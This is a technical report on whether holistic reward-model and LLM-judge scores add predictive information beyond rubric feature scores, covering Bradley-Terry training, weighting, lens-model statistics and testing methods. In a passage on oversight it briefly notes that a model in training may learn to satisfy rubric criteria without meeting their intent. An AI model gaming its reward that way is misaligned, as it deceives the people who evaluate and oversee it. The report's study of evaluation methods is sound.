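# Whether holistic reward scores add information beyond the features they are built from

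## Holistic scores, feature scores and the two questions about them

Developers of language models score answers to compare models and to train them. A holistic score is a single mark for an answer's overall quality, given by a person or by a program standing in for one. Feature scores are separate marks for named aspects of the answer, such as accuracy and clarity, which are then combined into a total. Some systems use both kinds of score. In those systems, it is unclear whether the holistic score adds anything that the feature scores lack, and whether a total that includes both gives some qualities more weight than anyone intended.

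### Reward models

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, a score for the answer's quality. Developers usually build one by attaching a small output layer to an existing language model. This layer turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into the score. People pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, without scoring either, and training adjusts the model so that its scores fit their choices.

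The statistics behind this step go back to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry on paired comparisons, a method that found most of its early uses, according to Bradley, in *Paired Comparisons*, in food technology, marketing research and sport. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that a person prefers the first:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

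Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. If one answer scores one point higher, its chance is about 73 per cent, and if it scores two points higher, about 88 per cent.

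Training uses a large collection of human choices. For each pair the penalty is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $y_c$ is the answer the person chose and $y_r$ the one they rejected. The penalty is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below. An optimisation algorithm adjusts the model to lower the average penalty. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) still calls this objective typical. A recent example is the reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models. Its developers built it on a 72-billion-parameter language model, trained it in one pass through their preference pairs, and treated its score as a proxy for quality.

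Nathan Lambert points out in his online textbook, the RLHF Book, that only differences between scores matter in this formula. Adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged. The score therefore has no natural zero, and its unit is unrelated to that of a clarity mark from 1 to 10. Anyone who combines the two has to choose a common scale first, and that choice affects how much each one counts.

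Developers use the finished score in two main ways. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model also scores the language model's answers, but an algorithm then updates the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This training usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

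This procedure includes no explicit measure of accuracy or clarity, so anything that influenced people's choices can end up in the score. In *Lecture 8* of the course that goes with the textbook, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste among the things that one reward number compresses, along with the annotators' psychology and culture and the interface they used.

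### Language-model judges

A language-model judge does a similar job without special training. Developers give a general-purpose language model written instructions on how to judge, then the prompt and one or more answers, and the model replies with a score or a choice. The instructions for MT-Bench, an early and widely copied test of chat models, list helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as features to consider. The judge then gives one holistic verdict (the first answer, the second, or a tie) rather than a score for each feature.

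Judges and reward models have become harder to tell apart. *Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes scalar reward models, which output a score directly, from generative ones, which write a short critique first, and reasoning ones, which use more computation to deliberate before they decide. A reader can check a critique, but most of these systems still end in a single overall decision, so their output is holistic for the purposes of this report.

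### Rubrics and feature scores

Feature scores usually come from a rubric, a written set of marking criteria. Rubrics originated in educational assessment. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric for language models as a set of criteria that are explicit, clearly structured and divided into mutually independent units, each of which can be checked separately and repeatably. An analytic rubric grades each dimension on a scale, for example clarity from 1 to 10. An atomic rubric breaks quality into yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer about a medicine gives the maximum daily dose.

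The units are meant to be independent but may not be. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (Yuan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubric-based reward models that has not been peer reviewed, notes that criteria can overlap, depend on one another or conflict. Designers tend to treat overlap as a defect. For example, *Prosa* (Malaquias et al., 2026), an evaluation of language models on Brazilian Portuguese chats, builds on a procedure that splits coarse criteria into finer ones and discards those that overlap or conflict.

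Getting from several verdicts to one number takes a further step. In explicit aggregation, the judge marks each criterion separately and a formula combines the marks, most often a weighted average:

$$F(s) = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $s_i$ is the score on criterion $i$ and $w_i$ the weight the designer gives it. Many systems set all the weights to 1, which amounts to a claim that every criterion matters equally. Others use rules that no weighted average can express, for instance a veto for unsafe answers. In implicit aggregation, the judge sees the whole rubric and returns one overall score, and nobody observes how it traded the criteria off.

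*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses "holistic" in a different sense, for a judge that reads the entire rubric at once but returns one verdict per criterion, and so produces feature scores.

### Three ways to a total

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood-pressure tablets. The answer correctly explains what each drug does, in short, plain sentences, but doesn't say whether they can be taken together. On scales from 0 to 10, a judge gives the answer 9 for accuracy, since everything in it is true, and 8 for clarity, but 4 for overall quality.

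Developers can rate the same answer poor, very good or middling, depending on which scores they use. A developer who uses only the holistic score records a 4. One who uses feature scores, weighting accuracy at 60 per cent and clarity at 40 per cent, gets 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 8 = 8.6. A third developer averages the two results and gets 6.3.

The mixed route can also arise unplanned. In *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) had a language model score answers on 13 features and combined the scores in a weighted sum. Most of the features are narrow, such as factuality, readability, repetitiveness and excessive length. But one, helpfulness, is close to an overall verdict, especially since the human choices they wanted to predict were also about helpfulness. They advise choosing features diverse enough to cover what people prefer without overlapping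 too much, but a general score overlaps with narrow ones almost by definition.

### Prediction and weighting

One question is whether the overall score helps predict a given outcome, such as which answer a user will prefer, how an expert will rate an answer, or whether a claim in it is correct. Suppose someone makes the best prediction they can from the accuracy and clarity scores, then learns the overall score as well. If the prediction improves, the overall score has added information. The result depends on the outcome, since an overall score might help predict what users like but not factual errors.

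The other question concerns weighting. Suppose a developer has decided how much accuracy and clarity should count, and then adds the overall score to the total. If the overall score rises with clarity, clarity enters the total twice, once through its own score and once through the overall score.

Suppose that, across many answers, the judge's overall score rises by 0.8 for each extra point of clarity and by 0.2 for each extra point of accuracy, because the judge favours fluent prose. The third developer's total is 0.3 × accuracy + 0.2 × clarity + 0.5 × overall. An extra point of clarity then adds 0.6 to the total, 0.2 directly and 0.4 through the overall score. An extra point of accuracy adds 0.4, 0.3 directly and 0.1 through the overall score. The developer wanted accuracy to count for 60 per cent and clarity for 40, but the effective weights are the reverse.

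Suppose first that the judge follows this pattern exactly, so that the overall score always equals 0.2 × accuracy + 0.8 × clarity. The score then adds no information, because anyone could calculate it from the two feature scores, and adding it to them only counts them again. In the ibuprofen case, however, the pattern gives 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 8 = 8.2, and the judge gave 4. The difference of −4.2, which accuracy and clarity do not predict, comes from the missing advice about the combination. If users also dislike answers with such gaps, the overall score improves the forecast, but it still counts clarity twice in the third developer's total. Showing that a holistic score adds information therefore does not justify a particular sum, because the same score can add information and double-count features.

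How the weights are set also matters. Go and colleagues fitted theirs to human choices instead of setting them by hand. They put every feature score on a common scale and used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a choice between two options. Fitted weights can adjust for overlap. If, in the exact pattern described earlier, the best forecast of what people prefer is 0.6 × accuracy + 0.4 × clarity, a fit that includes the overall score could give weights of 0.5 to accuracy, 0 to clarity and 0.5 to the overall score, which produces the same forecast. The clarity score then seems worthless, though clarity matters as much as before. Fixed weights don't adjust for overlap, so if a designer gives clarity a weight of 0.2, its total weight is 0.2 plus whatever the overall score adds.

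A high correlation does not answer the prediction question either. Accuracy and clarity might predict the overall score closely for most of a thousand answers but miss badly on the few that contain a dangerous omission. If the features leave much of the overall score unexplained, the cause may just be a careless judge.

### Two senses of "built from"

People often describe a holistic score as built from features, which can mean two different things. One is that a formula produces the score. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, calls its total a holistic score, but the researchers calculated it from the marks on the individual criteria. Neither the human raters nor the language models gave a holistic score themselves. Because the marks fully determine such a total, it can't add any information about the essay that they lack.

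In the other sense, a person or model reads the answer and gives it an overall score, and the features are used afterwards to describe what that score seems to depend on. Reward models trained on people's choices produce scores of this kind, as do judges that receive only the answer and a request for a mark. Such a score is based on the same text as the feature scores, and it can respond to something in the text that no feature covers. An analyst may find that accuracy and clarity account for most of the score on the answers examined, but the score is still not calculated from them.

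Implicit aggregation falls somewhere between the two. The judge is given both the criteria and the answer. The criteria should constrain its score, but the score can also reflect qualities of the answer that they don't cover. A judge that writes the feature scores first and an overall score immediately afterwards is also hard to classify, because the overall score may depend on the answer or on the feature scores it has just written.

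People who oversee AI systems can inspect feature scores more easily than holistic ones. A reviewer can check the claims in an answer and dispute its 9 for accuracy, and when the total climbs during training, a developer can see which feature drove it. A single number allows little of this, and Go and colleagues count that opacity among the main faults of standard preference models. But a list of features covers only what its writers thought of. Yuan and colleagues warn that a fixed rubric can become incomplete or exploitable as the model in training changes, since the model may learn to satisfy the criteria without doing what they were meant to ensure. A holistic score might reflect the missing warning about ibuprofen even though nobody wrote a criterion for it. It might equally reflect length, a confident tone or the taste of the people who supplied the comparisons, and an overseer can't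 tell which from the number alone.

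## When an overall score adds information, and how to test it

Write $H$ for an answer's holistic score, $F$ for the full list of its feature scores and $Y$ for the outcome. The holistic score adds nothing to a forecast of the outcome exactly when $Y$ and $H$ are independent given $F$:

$$Y \perp H \mid F$$

This means that among answers with identical feature scores, the chance of any outcome is the same whatever the overall score. Suppose users like 65 per cent of the answers that a judge marked 9 for accuracy and 8 for clarity. If they like 65 per cent of those with an overall score of 4 and 65 per cent of those with an overall score of 9, the overall score adds no information within this group. If the figures are 40 and 90 per cent, it does add information. The condition holds only if the overall score adds no information in any such group.

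The amount of added information has a standard measure, the conditional mutual information:

$$I(Y;H \mid F) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(Y \mid F,H)}{p(Y \mid F)}\right]$$

Here $p(Y \mid F)$ is the probability of the actual outcome under the best possible forecast from the feature scores, $p(Y \mid F,H)$ is the same probability when the forecast also uses the holistic score, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over answers. The measure is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the condition holds. It equals the reduction in log loss from adding the holistic score. Log loss is the average of $-\log p$ over the outcomes that occurred, the same penalty used in reward-model training. In the example, if half the answers have a holistic score of 4 and half a 9, adding that score lowers the best forecast's log loss from 0.65 to 0.50, so the measure is 0.15.

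*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) used this condition to test whether physicians add anything to an algorithm. The study examined emergency department decisions to admit or discharge patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. The features were the nine inputs to a standard risk score, and the outcome was whether the patient should have been hospitalized, judged in retrospect. The risk score was arguably more accurate than the physicians, but their decisions still contained information about the outcome that the nine inputs lacked.

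A simple model in the same paper explains how this can happen. Suppose the outcome is $X + U$ plus noise. An algorithm uses only $X$, while an expert sees both $X$ and $U$ but registers only whether each is above or below zero. The algorithm can be more accurate because the expert discards so much detail, yet only the expert's forecast reflects $U$. Similarly, a holistic score can predict worse than the feature scores and still improve predictions when combined with them. Comparing the accuracy of the two kinds of score therefore doesn't show whether the holistic score adds information.

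### Scores calculated from the features

If a formula produces $H$ from $F$ alone, the condition always holds, even if someone adds random noise to the result. But if the formula is not linear, a researcher who fits a linear model can wrongly conclude that the condition fails.

Suppose accuracy and clarity are pass-or-fail marks, all four combinations are equally common, and users like an answer exactly when it passes both. Let the overall score be 1 if an answer passes both and 0 otherwise. A linear regression that predicts whether users like an answer from the two marks adds half a point for each pass, and its $R^2$, the share of the variance it explains, is two-thirds. Adding the overall score as a third predictor raises $R^2$ to 1, a perfect prediction. The overall score only supplies a combination of the marks that the regression lacked, and a regression with a term for passing both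 would have reached 1 without it.

### What the remainder can contain

A score that comes from reading the answer may not meet the condition. The part of the score that the features don't predict may then help a forecast, depending on where that part comes from.

The missing advice in the ibuprofen answer is an unlisted quality. If the designer adds a criterion for it and the judge scores that criterion accurately, $F$ will contain the information and the overall score will lose its advantage.

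The remainder can also reflect interactions between listed features. For example, a judge may reject unsafe answers however clear they are. As with the yes-or-no marks, a better model of the same feature scores removes the gain.

An overall score is harder to reproduce from feature scores when the features' weights change with the question. Suppose half the questions in a test ask for facts, and users judge those answers purely on accuracy. The other half ask for stories, and users judge those purely on style. Accuracy and style are uncorrelated and vary equally. The best forecast from the two feature scores alone is their average, which explains half the variance in users' judgments. A judge that has read the question can apply the right standard and explain all of it. No model of the two feature scores can match this, however flexible, because it lacks the type of question. A researcher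 who adds the question type to $F$ can then explain all the variance too. Whether an overall score adds information therefore always depends on the list of features, and a short addition to the list may reverse the finding.

A judge's bias can also add information. If both the judge and users favour long answers, its score helps predict which answers users will choose, though not necessarily which contain factual errors. Random variation between calls to the judge predicts no outcome, and it obscures any other information in the part of the score that the features don't explain.

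### Two measurements of one quality

An overall score can add information even if it only measures a listed feature a second time. Suppose the outcome $Y$ has variance 1, the feature score is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1, and the holistic score is $Y$ plus independent noise of variance 1. Each score alone explains $1/(1+1) = 0.50$ of the variance in the outcome. Averaging them reduces the noise variance to 0.5, because independent errors partly cancel, so together they explain $1/(1+0.5) = 0.67$.

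The gain of 0.17 is real, since anyone who has only these two scores forecasts better with both. But a second feature score with its own independent noise would have produced the same gain, so the gain is no evidence that the holistic score measures a quality missing from the list.

This result assumes that the errors are independent. If the noise in the two scores has correlation $\rho$, together they explain $2/(3+\rho)$ of the variance. This is 0.57 at $\rho = 0.5$ and 0.50 at $\rho = 1$, where the scores are identical and the gain is zero. A judge that writes its feature scores and then its overall score in one reply may well repeat a misreading in both, which would move the gain closer to zero.

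Better measurement of the feature exposes the difference between a repeated measurement and a new quality. If a researcher averages several feature scores with independent noise, less remains for the holistic score to correct:

| Feature scores averaged | Variance explained by features | With the holistic score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.03 |
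| 9 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.01 |

In a contrasting case, the outcome depends equally on accuracy and on an unlisted quality unrelated to accuracy. If the feature score measures accuracy with the same amount of noise as before, and the holistic score measures the unlisted quality equally well, the holistic score adds 0.25. It still adds 0.25 no matter how many times the researcher measures accuracy.

### The lens model equation

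Psychologists worked out the arithmetic of this problem long before language models, in research on how people judge things they can't observe directly. In Egon Brunswik's lens model, a person infers a hidden quantity from visible cues. Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026), in *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained*, give the example of a tourist in Manhattan who estimates the heights of skyscrapers from cues such as the number of floors. When answers are scored, the feature scores correspond to the cues, the holistic score to the estimate, and the outcome to the true height. *Path Models of Vocal Emotion Communication* credits the model's equation to Hammond, Hursch and Todd, and to Tucker.

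To derive it, put $Y$ and $H$ on scales where each has variance 1, and fit a linear regression of each on the features. This splits both into a predicted part and a remainder:

$$Y = \hat{Y} + e_Y, \qquad H = \hat{H} + e_H$$

Least-squares regression leaves remainders that have no correlation with any feature, and so none with $\hat{Y}$ or $\hat{H}$, which are weighted sums of features. The correlation between $Y$ and $H$ therefore has only two sources, the relation between the predicted parts and the relation between the remainders. Let $R_Y^2$ be the share of variance in the outcome that the features explain, and $R_H^2$ the share they explain in the holistic score. The predicted parts then have standard deviations $R_Y$ and $R_H$, the remainders have $\sqrt{1-R_Y^2}$ and $\sqrt{1-R_H^2}$, and

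$$r_{YH} = G\,R_Y R_H + C\sqrt{(1-R_Y^2)(1-R_H^2)}$$

where $G$ is the correlation between the predicted parts and $C$ the correlation between the remainders.

What the holistic score adds to the regression follows in a few steps. Its predicted part is a weighted sum of features that the regression already contains, so only $e_H$ is new. This remainder has no correlation with $\hat{Y}$, so the only part of the outcome it can explain is $e_Y$, which has variance $1-R_Y^2$. It explains a share $C^2$ of that. Hence

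$$\Delta R^2 = C^2\,(1-R_Y^2)$$

If the features explain 0.64 of the variance in the outcome and the remainders correlate at 0.3, the gain is $0.09 \times 0.36 = 0.032$.

The formula doesn't include $R_H^2$, which measures how well the features predict the holistic score and which some studies of judges report as schematic adherence. A high $R_H^2$ therefore doesn't show that the overall score is redundant, unless the prediction is perfect and leaves no remainder. With $C$ at 0.3, the gain is 0.032 whether the features explain half of the holistic score or 96 per cent of it. In practice, though, the remainder at 96 per cent is small, and rounding the score to a whole number may destroy much of the information in it.

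The plain correlation between the holistic score and the outcome is no better a guide to whether the score adds information. If $R_Y$ is still 0.8, a score with $R_H = 0.95$, $G = 1$ and $C = 0$ correlates with the outcome at 0.76 but adds nothing. A score with $R_H = 0.5$, $G = 0.5$ and $C = 0.3$ correlates at 0.36 but adds the 0.032 to $R^2$.

Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, cite an average $C$ of .08 from earlier research and leave the term out of their own analysis because it is so small. With $R_Y^2$ at 0.64, a $C$ of .08 gives a gain of about 0.002. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a researcher needs about 85 independent answers if $C$ is 0.3 and about 1,200 if it is .08.

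A value of $C$ above zero does not identify the source of the gain. Kaufmann and colleagues call $C$ non-linear knowledge, while Scholten and colleagues list idiosyncratic associations and configurality (judging cues as a pattern) among its possible causes. Repeated measurement can also produce a positive $C$. In the example with two noisy scores of one quality, $C$ is 0.58 even though the holistic score contains nothing new. A $C$ of zero does not prove that the holistic score is useless, because the equation covers only straight-line relations.

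### The nested-model test

The usual test compares two models that have the same predictors, except that one also includes the holistic score. For scores of language-model answers, a careful version of this test has six steps.

1. Collect answers to many prompts, with an outcome for each answer or each pair of answers. Obtain the holistic score and the feature scores in separate calls to the judge, so that one can't simply copy the other.
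2. Build the baseline from the feature scores, the type of question and the length of the answer. Allow interactions, and try a flexible model such as a set of decision trees alongside the linear one. If the outcome is a choice between two answers, use the differences between their scores.
3. Fit a second model of the same kind with the holistic score added, and take the same trouble over its settings.
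4. Compare the two models on prompts that neither has seen. All answers to a prompt must fall on the same side of the split. Use log loss if the outcome is a choice or a yes-or-no fact, and squared error if it is a rating.
5. Bootstrap by prompt: draw prompts at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original, recompute the difference in loss, and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95 per cent of the results gives an interval for the gain.
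6. Measure the features several more times, average them, and run the comparison again.

Improvements in log loss are easier to picture as changes in probability. A fall from 0.60 to 0.58 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to people's actual choices in the test cases rose from about 0.55 to 0.56.

The difference this test measures estimates the conditional mutual information, with some error. A baseline that predicts less accurately than the features allow raises the estimate, and a larger model that falls short of its own best lowers it. Comparing a crude weighted sum of the features with a well-tuned model that includes the overall score therefore makes the score look more informative than it is.

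Step 5 matters because answers to the same prompt are not independent evidence. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had usable verdicts on 180 short answers to just 13 questions. When he resampled the questions, one difference that he had measured as almost exactly zero had an interval from −0.073 to +0.074. Treating the 180 answers as independent could have made the estimate look more precise than it was.

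Alur and colleagues offer a test that needs no model of the outcome. Applied to holistic scores, the test first pairs answers that have the same or nearly the same feature scores. A computer then swaps the two holistic scores within each pair with probability one half, and repeats this to produce many shuffled versions of the data. If the holistic score adds nothing, the shuffled versions should fit the outcomes as well as the original does. If the original fits better than 99 per cent of them, chance is an unlikely explanation. The researchers measure fit by squared error, but the holistic score doesn't have to be on the same scale as the outcome, because a swap only rearranges the same scores.

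The answers in each pair must match closely. If they differ in clarity, swapping their scores also disturbs the link between clarity and the outcome, which can cause a false alarm. Alur and colleagues prove a bound on the false alarm rate that grows with the number of pairs and the mismatch within them. For example, if the chance of either arrangement of scores within a pair differs from one half by up to 0.001, the bound rises by almost ten percentage points with 100 pairs. Close matches are harder to find when there are many features, so the test suits a short rubric better than a list of 50 criteria. The test also shows only whether the overall score adds information, while the nested models show how much.

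*Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts this test to college advisers, using the adviser's action in place of a forecast and administrative data as the features. An adviser's action can change a student's results as well as predict them. Similarly, if the people who supply the outcome ratings see the holistic score first, it may predict their ratings by influencing them, so they should rate the answers without seeing it.

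### Noisy feature scores

A regression can control for a feature only as well as the feature is measured. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools over 120 summer days. Both rise with the temperature, and their correlation is .49. The correlation vanishes (−.02) after controlling for the recorded temperature, but a correlation of .33 remains after controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot the day felt. These ratings have a reliability of 0.40, meaning that 40 per cent of their variance reflects the real quantity and the rest is error. In 92 per cent of 10,000 simulations, ice cream sales seemed to predict deaths "over and above" heat.

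They then calculated how often a standard test at the 5 per cent level would make this mistake in other settings:

| Observations | Correlation | Error rate at reliability 0.4 | Error rate at reliability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 12% | 7% |
| 120 | 0.5 | 20% | 9% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

More data makes the problem worse. With a large sample, the regression can detect even a small remaining effect of the badly measured feature, and it attributes that effect to the other predictor. Developers are at particular risk because they can have a language model score tens of thousands of answers cheaply. The error rate tends to peak when reliability is between 0.3 and 0.7.

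Whether such a result is an error depends on the claim. A developer who wants to predict user choices from the available scores does get a better prediction, as in the example of two noisy measurements. But if a researcher concludes that the overall score measures a quality missing from the rubric, these error rates apply.

Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which treat each score as a true value plus error and estimate the relations between the true values. In data on 604 people, they compared two personality questionnaires that measure three traits under the same names. Ordinary regression often showed both versions of a trait independently predicting behaviour, but the structural models almost never did. If a researcher has only one score for each feature and can't estimate its reliability, they suggest repeating the analysis across a range of assumed reliabilities.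 For example, if the overall score contributes only when the clarity score's reliability is assumed to be below 0.6, readers can judge how plausible such a low reliability is.

Even a correct adjustment for noise doesn't show which way the influence runs. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* points out that the same statistical test is used for confounding, mediation and incremental prediction, and that all three can produce the same correlations. Clarity may raise the overall score, or the judge's general impression may affect the clarity score (a halo effect). A regression on the finished scores can't distinguish between these.

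A language model's reliability is easy to misjudge because repeating the same call doesn't produce an independent judgment. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 LLM judges score 2,377 student essays at least three times each, except that one judge became unavailable before it could score the English essays. One or two calls were enough for a highly repeatable score, but on three of the four English essay sets, the averaged scores still predicted human marks less accurately than a second trained human did. Averaging reduces the random variation between calls but leaves the judge's consistent mistakes in place. If a holistic score corrects some of those mistakes, its gain will remain however many identical calls are averaged, and can be mistaken for evidence that the score measures a new quality. Step 6 therefore needs different wordings of the instructions, different judges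 or human scores.

Zhu shows that a textbook reliability coefficient, which requires only one round of scoring, cannot be used instead because it does not isolate the judge's errors. He built short science answers with known contents, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check each against a list of ten claims, and computed KR-20, a coefficient for how consistently a set of yes-or-no items ranks the answers. KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts, which contain no errors. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72 per cent, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality. Anyone who entered 0.52 as the reliability of the checklist totals in a structural model would treat almost half the variance as error, even if the totals were perfect. The model would then over-correct and might hide a real gain from the holistic score.

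### Unstable weights and optimistic fits

Many studies judge the value of an overall score by its weight in the fitted model. This works badly when the features predict the overall score well (high $R_H^2$), because the variance of the weight grows by a factor of $1/(1-R_H^2)$. At $R_H^2 = 0.95$ the factor is 20, so the standard error is about 4.5 times what it would be for a score unrelated to the features. The weight may be large in one sample of prompts and negative in the next, with the clarity weight moving the opposite way, while the forecasts hardly change. The comparison of losses in step 4 avoids this problem.

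To find out whether the overall score is a better measure than the clarity score, a researcher should test the difference between their weights directly. A researcher might instead conclude that the overall score is better because only its weight is significant. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that this inference can be wrong in up to 50 to 65 per cent of cases when the two are equally good.

Measuring fit on the training data overstates it, because adding a predictor to a least-squares regression can't lower $R^2$. Suppose a researcher has 200 answers with 13 feature scores that explain 0.64 of the variance, then adds an overall score and its interaction with each feature. If those 14 new terms were noise, $R^2$ would still rise by 0.027 on average, nearly as much as the real gain of 0.032 in the earlier example. Fit is also overstated if someone tries 20 wordings of the overall question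 and reports the one that did best on the test prompts, because choosing a wording this way effectively makes those prompts training data.

### Outcome labels that reflect surface form

All of these tests take the outcome labels as given. If surface cues alone can predict many of the labels, a holistic score may add information merely by picking up those cues. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, trained simple predictors on length, punctuation, formatting and similar surface properties to guess which of two answers was labelled as better. Compared with 50 per cent by chance, the predictors were right on 67.4 per cent of the human votes in MT-Bench and 62.4 per cent of the pairs in RewardBench, a widely used set for testing reward models.

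RewardBench already controls for length by requiring that preferred answers be no longer than rejected ones. This made shortness a cue instead, and choosing the shorter answer is correct on 59.7 per cent of pairs. RM-Bench, which deliberately presents each pair at three levels of style, came closest to chance at 54.7 per cent.

Chen and colleagues' figures only partly support their claim that predictors do better when given both answers than when scoring answers one at a time. On a common scale that corrects for chance, the MT-Bench result rises from 0.300 to 0.348 when the predictor is given pairs, but the RewardBench result falls from 0.303 to 0.249.

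If a rubric covers accuracy and clarity, but the judge's overall score and the human votes also favour long answers, the overall score will pass the nested-model test. The baseline in step 2 includes length for this reason, and should include formatting too. If the gain disappears once the baseline has both, the overall score was a proxy for length or formatting. This doesn't settle whether length is a flaw in the labels or something users really want, and Chen and colleagues say they can't tell which explains the MT-Bench votes. A checkable outcome, such as whether an answer's claims are correct, avoids part of this problem.

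### Changing one feature at a time

Regression uses existing answers, in which good qualities tend to occur together. Careful writers, for example, are often both clear and accurate, and they remember to include warnings. A researcher can separate these qualities by changing one thing in an answer and having the judge score both versions. Any consistent difference in the scores can then be attributed to the edit.

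For the ibuprofen answer, the researcher could add a sentence on whether the two drugs are safe together. If accuracy stays at 9 and clarity at 8 while the overall score rises from 4 to 8, the overall score responds to something the feature scores don't measure. If users also prefer the edited version, that same quality affects the outcome. Together, the two results identify a specific source of added information, which a positive $C$ can't do.

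Chen and colleagues ran a large experiment of this kind to audit construct validity, meaning whether a judge measures what it is supposed to measure. In this case, that was whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits made the claim broader, such as changing "some" to "all", and others made it more definite, such as deleting "may". Control edits changed only the format, register or clause order. Three people labelled the 478 edited pairs without knowing which version was the original, and the researchers kept an edit only if a majority agreed that it had the intended effect.

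The researchers recorded two figures for each of seven judges. Invariance is the share of control edits that left the verdict unchanged, and sensitivity is the share of real changes that altered it. A judge could get perfect invariance by never changing its verdict, or perfect sensitivity by always changing it, so neither figure means much alone. To compare the judges fairly, the researchers asked each for a graded score and chose cut-offs that kept invariance at 0.90 or above. Average invariance was then 0.945 and average sensitivity 0.319. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected 56 per cent of the changes, and the weakest, Llama 4 Scout, detected 9 per cent. Judges detected broader claims more often (38 per cent) than more definite ones (26 per cent). The paper's abstract reports how the two kinds of overclaiming respond to instructions to be accurate, but the researchers had not measured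 that effect.

These results make it harder to interpret how scores change after an edit. If someone deletes a hedge and the accuracy score doesn't change, the rubric may still cover the edit, because the accuracy judge may have missed it. In that case, an overall score that does change is a better measure of accuracy, but a better accuracy judge would remove that advantage. People have to decide which listed feature, if any, an edit should affect.

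It is also hard to make an edit that changes only one feature. Chen and colleagues wanted some control edits that only added length, so they had a language model pad sentences with phrases like "as is well known". The annotators found that most of the padded sentences made a different claim from the originals, because the phrases changed the meaning. An automatic filter for such phrases cut the share of sentences with changed claims from 67 to 11 per cent of 46 items, but the annotators still disagreed too often about the padding edits, and the researchers dropped them. Adding a drug warning to an answer raises the same problem, because it also makes the answer longer. The researcher can compare that edit with a second one that adds a harmless sentence of equal length.

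An edit can't show how much the holistic score adds across real answers, because that depends on how often the edited quality varies in them. If nearly every answer about medicines already includes the warning, an overall score that responds strongly when it is missing will hardly improve the average forecast, though it may still identify the few answers that could hurt someone.

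## What studies of human judges found

Decades before anyone scored chatbot answers, psychologists asked whether a clinician's or admissions officer's overall judgment improves on a prediction calculated from test scores.

### Collecting information and combining it

Jack Sawyer's 1966 review, *Measurement and Prediction, Clinical and Statistical*, separated collecting information from combining it, two steps that earlier comparisons had treated as one. Information can be collected through human judgment, as in an interview, or with an instrument such as a questionnaire. Either a person or a formula can then combine it. For example, an interviewer's rating of an applicant's motivation comes from judgment, but an admissions office can still put it into a formula.

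Sawyer distinguished eight methods. In mechanical synthesis, a formula takes the expert's overall prediction as an input alongside the test scores. This is the human counterpart of adding a holistic score to feature scores, and it directly tests whether the expert's judgment adds information. In clinical synthesis, the expert sees the formula's prediction before deciding. In the studies Sawyer reviewed, formulas generally combined information better than people did, even when people had seen the formula's prediction. He concluded that experts might contribute most by supplying judgments for a formula to combine.

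### Experts against formulas

Most later studies compared experts with formulas instead of combining the two. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of hiring and education. With one partial exception, the experts had all the information the formulas used, and often more. The figures below are average correlations between the predictions and later outcomes.

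| Outcome | Formula | Experts' holistic prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
| Advancement at work | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in job training | .31 | .16 |
| Grades | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic achievement | .47 | .46 |

Under the strictest correction for overfitting, the formulas lost their advantage on two of the five outcomes, but the experts did not outperform them on any. Dawes (1979), in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, presents evidence that even a sum with equal rather than fitted weights predicts better than clinical intuition. In a wider set of studies on health and behaviour, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, found formulas about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Formulas were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis.

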